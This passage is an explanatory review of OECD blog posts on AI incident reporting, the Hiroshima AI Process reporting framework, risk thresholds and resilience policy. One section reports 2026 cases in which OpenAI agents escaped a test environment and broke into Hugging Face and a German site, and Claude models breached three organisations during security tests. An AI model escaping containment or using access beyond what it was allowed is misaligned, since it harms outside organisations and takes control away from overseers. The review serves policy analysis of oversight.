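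Other evidence also points to growth, though mostly in particular kinds of harm. TIME analyzed the AI Incident Database and reports that cases of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. But this database also draws on the press, and its editors note that deepfake scams are prominent in their trends because they are prominent in reporting. Two collections that depend on the news can share its biases, so their agreement only weakly confirms the growth.

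AIM's data are better suited to studying the coverage itself. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the records into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. A falling share can show a regulator that press attention has shifted to other themes, but the underlying problem may still be growing.

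### Beyond the news

The OECD expects the media reports that AIM draws on to capture only a subset of incidents. It calls them a useful starting point and wants to add direct submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

An example from the OECD's March 2025 post, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, suggests how small the subset may be. Rispal and co-authors begin with a woman who lost €830,000 to someone who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt, then add that France recorded over 130,000 online scams in 2023. That figure doesn't show how many scams involved AI, but if even a tenth did, France alone had over 13,000 cases that year. At its recent rate, AIM adds about 8,000 records a year for all kinds of harm worldwide.

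Some harms are also hard for the victims to notice. The same post describes a healthcare system that gave White patients priority over Black patients because it used cost as a measure of medical need. Patients who waited longer could not have known why, and a journalist could report it only after someone had analysed the system. News monitoring is likely to be better at detecting fraud, crashes and celebrity deepfakes than this kind of discrimination.

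Direct submissions would require a standard form, which the common reporting framework is meant to provide. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing sources: the AI Incident Database and three of the OECD's own, including AIM. They reduced these to 29 criteria. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 were included for detail that the authors considered essential.

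Every report must include seven of the 29 items:

- a title;
- a description;
- supporting material;
- information about the person submitting it;
- the severity;
- the type of harm;
- the connection between the AI system and the incident.

The framework makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it optional. This makes it easier for a bystander or victim to file a report with incomplete information. But without those details, an official may be unable to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or to identify high-risk systems, which is one of the framework's main aims. National authorities can make more of the criteria mandatory, and probably should.

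GPAI approved the report in December 2024, but this did not commit any government to using the framework. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it alongside their own reporting rules. They also planned to test it in AIM by letting people submit incidents, and the March 2025 post repeated that plan. In December 2026, three years after AIM's launch, it still depended on news reports, and its methodology page listed the submission process as under development and court rulings as a next step.

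### Accidents and attacks

McGregor and Grosse accept most of the framework. In the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, they say the framework is on its way to becoming the basis for a reporting standard and that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, were considering building on it. Their objection concerns security incidents, meaning those an attacker causes on purpose.

One of their examples is facial recognition. A camera system may fail to recognise people with certain features as human, and the OECD's criteria can describe the resulting harm. But people may also alter their features so that a home security camera does not detect them. To respond to this trick, a company needs to know how easy it is, how many people know about it and whether other products share the same components. A public warning does little harm and helps users protect themselves if attackers already know about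 a weakness, but if hardly anyone knows, it may be better to keep quiet until the company has fixed it.

The framework lets a report give the system's version, mention intentional misuse and explain how to reproduce the incident, but it has no field for how widely attackers know about a weakness or for a technical classification of it. The field on reproducing an incident could cause trouble on a public website, since filling it in can mean describing flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

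McGregor and Grosse suggest that the OECD could add fields that apply only to security incidents, or that organisations using the framework could flag such incidents and handle them through a separate process. Either way, they want a clear route from one process to the other, because what looks like an accident may reveal a weakness. Their case is convincing, and a separate process seems safer because much of the information would have to stay confidential at first. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) later advised governments to start with security incidents when they set up AI incident reporting.

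### The test-environment cases of 2026

Less than three weeks after McGregor published that advice, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to the AIM record *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026). *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July. AIM's 21 July record, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), correctly labels the case an incident.

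The case does not fit neatly into either of McGregor and Grosse's two groups. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion and needed the same information as any victim of an attack. But no person had set out to attack it, so for OpenAI the case was closer to an accident. This is a good argument for the route McGregor and Grosse recommend between the two processes.

AIM recorded the Hugging Face breach quickly, and by 6 September at least nine of its records included the case. One of them, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), is mainly about OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work for two weeks. AIM labelled this an incident too, although the pause was a response to harm it had already counted. The last of the nine, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the breach with a separate case at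 a German programming site. The four-day window probably explains much of the repetition, since a story that stays in the news for weeks can easily produce several records.

The labels also vary. In the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), the summary reports break-ins at several companies, but the explanation below it justifies the hazard label with "no indication of realized harm". The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) contains the same contradiction, probably because AIM's models write the summary from several articles, while the explanation seems to discuss just one. Anyone using AIM to count incidents should therefore read the individual records first.

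AIM relies on news articles, so it cannot detect an incident before it is reported. On 30 July, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. It found the cases in an internal review prompted by OpenAI's incident, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). A later record, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the breaches to between April and July, so the earliest had stayed out of public view for about three months or more. Once the news came out, AIM put all three breaches into a single record, so its totals can be too low as well as too high. The human editors of the AI Incident Database were more consistent. They list 16 reports under one incident number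 for one of the Anthropic breaches on the database's *AI evaluation organizations* page.

Legal reporting duties did not fill the gap either. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of the recent cases only from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned.

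Voluntary disclosure worked in these cases partly because one company's announcement led others to check their own records. It is less dependable when a company has something to lose. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's new law on advanced AI gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They also note that developers of openly downloadable models often cannot see what goes wrong when others run them, so reporting would have to include the businesses that deploy those models.

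An open submission form in AIM would let breached companies and outside researchers submit reports, but it could not make a developer search its own logs. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The OECD's 2024 definitions can already cover both, because a near miss can count as a hazard and the definitions include both the development and use of AI systems. A government could use these definitions in such a rule, but it would have to create the legal duty to report.

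## What does the blog say about managing the risks of advanced AI?

The AI Wonk's posts on advanced AI are mostly about what developers and governments can do before harm occurs. In late 2026 their most frequent subject was the G7's voluntary code from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Other posts propose ways to act on risks that nobody can yet measure well.

### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 offered the code as guidance to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions. Organisations should:

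1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what each system can do, its limits and its appropriate uses;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
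6. protect models, data and premises against outsiders and insiders;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety and on reducing risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

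The first action is the most detailed. Under it, developers should consider whether a system could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether models could copy themselves. They should test each system in secure environments and at several points in its life. However, the code sets no numerical limits, and many of its actions apply only "as appropriate". It rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety without defining "substantial", so two companies could follow the code and accept very different risks.

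The G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code, and the OECD launched the HAIP reporting framework in February 2025. Its questions fall under seven themes: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI content, research, and wider human interests. The first version had 39 questions, mostly open-ended, and no page limit.

The first 19 reports came from organisations as different as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fayston Preparatory School, according to the blog post *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025). In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 24 reports by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Of the 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees. The OECD counts 25 reports for the year and now says that it analysed them all in a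 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). However, the paper's abstract refers to 20 organisations, so the findings probably leave out the latest reports.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 to reach smaller companies and organisations that use AI, as well as those that build large models. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions that fit its role. It also includes direct questions about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out.

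At the launch, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list did not include Google or Anthropic, which had both reported in the first round, though organisations can report without pledging.

### What the new reports contain

In the OECD's post of 23 November 2026, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo draw on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Organisations submitted more reports in those four months than in the whole of 2025, but at most 31 of the 55 that had made a pledge (56%) had reported by then. The OECD had originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, and the November post gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for a forthcoming analysis, perhaps to include latecomers.

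Russo and Choi discuss AI agents in the OECD's post of 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for uses including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 (77%) report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 (62%) describe how they include agents in managing risk over a system's life. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can use and the other systems it connects to.

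The 31% is the most worrying of these figures. A model that behaves well in a chat window can do serious damage once it has access to a payment system, and testing the model alone would not reveal that risk. The assessment can be simple. One of the eight, a business in the smallest size class, checks what each AI tool can reach and what it could do without human action.

These shares are based on 26 organisations that volunteered to report, so each organisation accounts for almost four percentage points. A company with a handful of research agents counts as much as one with agents in thousands of product releases. Some organisations may assess whole systems without having mentioned it. But those that choose to report are probably more careful than most, so the share among all companies that use agents could well be lower than 31%.

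### Who is arguing for reporting?

OECD staff know the reports well and give the totals behind their counts, but they are assessing a tool their own organisation designed. Choi lists version 2.0 on a personal *Projects* page. The OECD also needs organisations to keep reporting, and a post that found the reports useless would not help it recruit them. The reports are public, so anyone who doubts the staff's counts can repeat them.

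In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman, Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, argues that agents have lengthened the chain of companies behind an AI product and made it harder to tell who is accountable. Goldman calls the patchwork of national rules "the real threat" and wants a common framework. Goldman has a commercial interest in this because Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, and a single voluntary framework would cost it less than different legal duties in every market. Salesforce also filed one of the first HAIP reports and contributed to version 2.0. Customers might also benefit from common rules, but Goldman does not show that those rules should be voluntary.

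Transparency is a competitive advantage only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. Bogen and colleagues found this difficult with the first reports, because 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. According to the blog post *G7 AI transparency reporting* (2025), participants also strongly object to any ranking of reports because it could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable but hard to reconcile with competing on transparency, since a customer choosing between two suppliers has to rank them somehow.

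In *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, who write from civil society, argue that companies can reuse much of their work on EU compliance. They cite a comparison by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements covered by the EU AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that 58% of these have "strong or partial alignment". Only about 46% of all the questions therefore align even partly, so companies would still save some work, but much less than one might expect from the 80% figure.

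A safety organisation has good reason to want both public reports and strong EU rules, and its case is stronger if companies see them as one task. Ségerie and Salter say that HAIP complements EU regulation and does not replace it. They also point out that HAIP reports are public, so a company that reuses its compliance work would make some of it available to customers and researchers.

### What a self-written report can show

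Both guest posts belong to an OECD series on the framework, and the most thorough criticism came from outside the blog. Bogen and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and conducted interviews. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate existing practices from planned ones. The questionnaire was partly responsible, since many questions asked whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer by saying it had a policy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, but this doesn't seem to have softened the criticism much.

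Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Being on the OECD's list does not mean that the OECD endorses the organisation or certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report, but someone else would usually have to discover the problem first.

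A description of a practice can reveal little about whether it works, as the test-environment cases of 2026 show. In its post on the first round, the OECD reported that organisations used secure testing environments. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that had reported, and in 2026 models from both companies broke into outside systems during tests. A company can describe its test environment truthfully and still be wrong about how secure it is, and finding that out in advance requires someone to try to break out of it.

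There is still a good case for the reports. Several participants said that writing one had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Business customers can use a supplier's report when negotiating a contract, and small companies can learn from the practices of larger ones. The framework also covers companies in countries that have no AI law, although Bogen and colleagues note that it excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support HAIP, such as Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. When a procedure fails, outsiders can compare what happened with what the company said it did.

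Most of these benefits would increase if readers could trust the answers more. Bogen and colleagues recommended more structured questions, separate guidance for developers and deployers, and clear information about which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. Version 2.0 partly adopts the first two recommendations. The changes the OECD announced at launch do not include the information about auditing, which would do the most to make the reports credible.

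### Thresholds and tests

HAIP reports describe how an organisation manages risk, but the code does not settle how much risk is too much. In March 2025 Choi and Dylan Rogers wrote about one possible answer in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of a discussion that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute had organised at the AI Action Summit. A threshold is a point, chosen in advance, above which a developer has to take further precautions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main types:

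- a **training compute threshold** depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model;
- a **capability threshold** depends on what a model can do and on which safeguards would be adequate;
- a **risk threshold** depends on the probability and severity of harm;
- a **red line** is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a risk threshold for aircraft. The chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Participants at the summit doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for advanced AI, because the systems keep changing and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair point about novelty, but a reactor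 has one main purpose. A general-purpose model may write poems for one user and attack software for another, so it has no obvious unit of use, like a flight hour, against which to measure risk.

Many developers use capability thresholds instead, because they can test a model against them. But it is hard to work out how much risk a capability creates. A model that gives accurate advice on one step in making a weapon may add little danger if the other steps remain hard, or a great deal if that step was the main obstacle. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also requires a value judgement, and participants warned that precise probabilities can hide this.

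For their survey, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold, and did not want either companies or governments to set them alone. They widely agreed that training compute should not by itself determine whether a system is unacceptably risky. Most thought companies should publicly disclose when they cross a threshold, but respondents did not agree on what else companies should do. That is a serious gap, because a threshold protects people only if crossing it has consequences. The researchers also did not ask directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the survey is weak evidence that experts want them.

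Capability thresholds depend on good tests, which are often lacking. Tiedrich (2026) writes in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that evaluations can mislead when models get inflated scores or when test conditions differ materially from real ones. According to Analysis Group's *Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), the five steps include balancing standard tests with customised ones, testing applications throughout their life cycles and tailoring evaluations to different actors in the supply chain.

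Standard and customised tests are hard to balance. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems needs a standard test to compare them, but it also needs to know how each performs on its own patients, and doing both costs money. Tiedrich suggests that better evaluation could eventually make trusted AI cheaper. This is possible if many buyers can share the results, but early users would probably pay more. The blog labels the post "Academia", and Tiedrich is a professor, but also runs a consultancy and is an affiliate of Analysis Group. Consultants may gain work from more demanding evaluations. The problem is still real, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred experts, also describes it.

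### Acting without reliable estimates

Governments have to make decisions before better tests arrive. In a post of 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé present a short guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The argument starts from the difference between risk and uncertainty. People usually assess a risk by estimating how likely an event is and how severe its effects would be. Under uncertainty, they cannot reliably estimate at least one of these.

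Much of what governments need to know about AI is uncertain in this sense. For example, they may know that advanced systems can help with certain cyberattacks, but not how much more frequent or severe attacks across the economy will become. They may choose the wrong policy if they act now, but conclusive data may come too late if they wait for it. Waiting also does not pause the use of AI. Régis and co-authors cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

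They therefore want governments to focus less on predicting each harm and more on how well society would cope with it. Policymakers should reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to adapt as they learn more. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations can reduce its vulnerability by making sure staff can still do the scheduling themselves. It can limit the spread of a failure by giving the agent no access to patient records or to other hospitals. It can stay adaptable by signing a contract that lets it change or withdraw the agent at short notice.

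The main attraction of this approach is that the hospital can take these precautions without knowing how likely the agent is to fail. They also help against failures that have nothing to do with AI. But a government with a limited budget still needs at least a rough estimate of where failure is most likely and would do the most harm, so that it can decide whether to protect hospitals, banks or power stations first.

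A more serious objection is that resilience may not be enough when harm is sudden or irreversible. Adapting helps only if people have time to learn and something left to protect. If someone steals a dangerous model and publishes it, nobody can recall all the copies. Well-prepared hospitals would save lives in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, but better rules afterwards would not help those who had already died. Reducing vulnerability and limiting spread do help in such cases if the measures are in place beforehand and designed for roughly the right threat.

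Régis and co-authors have a partial answer, because they argue only against focusing *solely* on prediction. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives resilience a critical role and calls for stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. But a resilient government still needs a way to decide when to stop a dangerous system that has not yet caused any harm.

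Red lines seem better suited to that decision. A government can apply one without estimating how likely someone is to misuse a model, as long as it can establish what the model can do. But a red line may block a system that would have been safe and useful, and it still relies on the evaluations that Tiedrich finds inadequate. Resilience looks like a sound basis for policy on fraud, outages and other harms from which people can recover. For irreversible harms, governments would also need red lines, and would have to agree on them while the evidence was still weak.

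### The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics

Organisations that follow this kind of advice still have to work out how to test a system or limit what an agent can reach. The OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is meant to help by collecting tools and measures in one place. A company worried about bias, for instance, can look there for a way to measure it. Version 2.0 of the HAIP framework links to the catalogue, and organisations can refer in their reports to tools they already use and contribute new ones. According to the OECD, ministers and heads of delegation to the Global Partnership on AI listed expanding the catalogue's resources among their priorities. This shows that governments support the catalogue, but not that companies use it or that their systems are safer as a result. The HAIP reports could provide some evidence of use if the OECD counted how many organisations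 cite a tool from the catalogue and recorded what they say they did with it.
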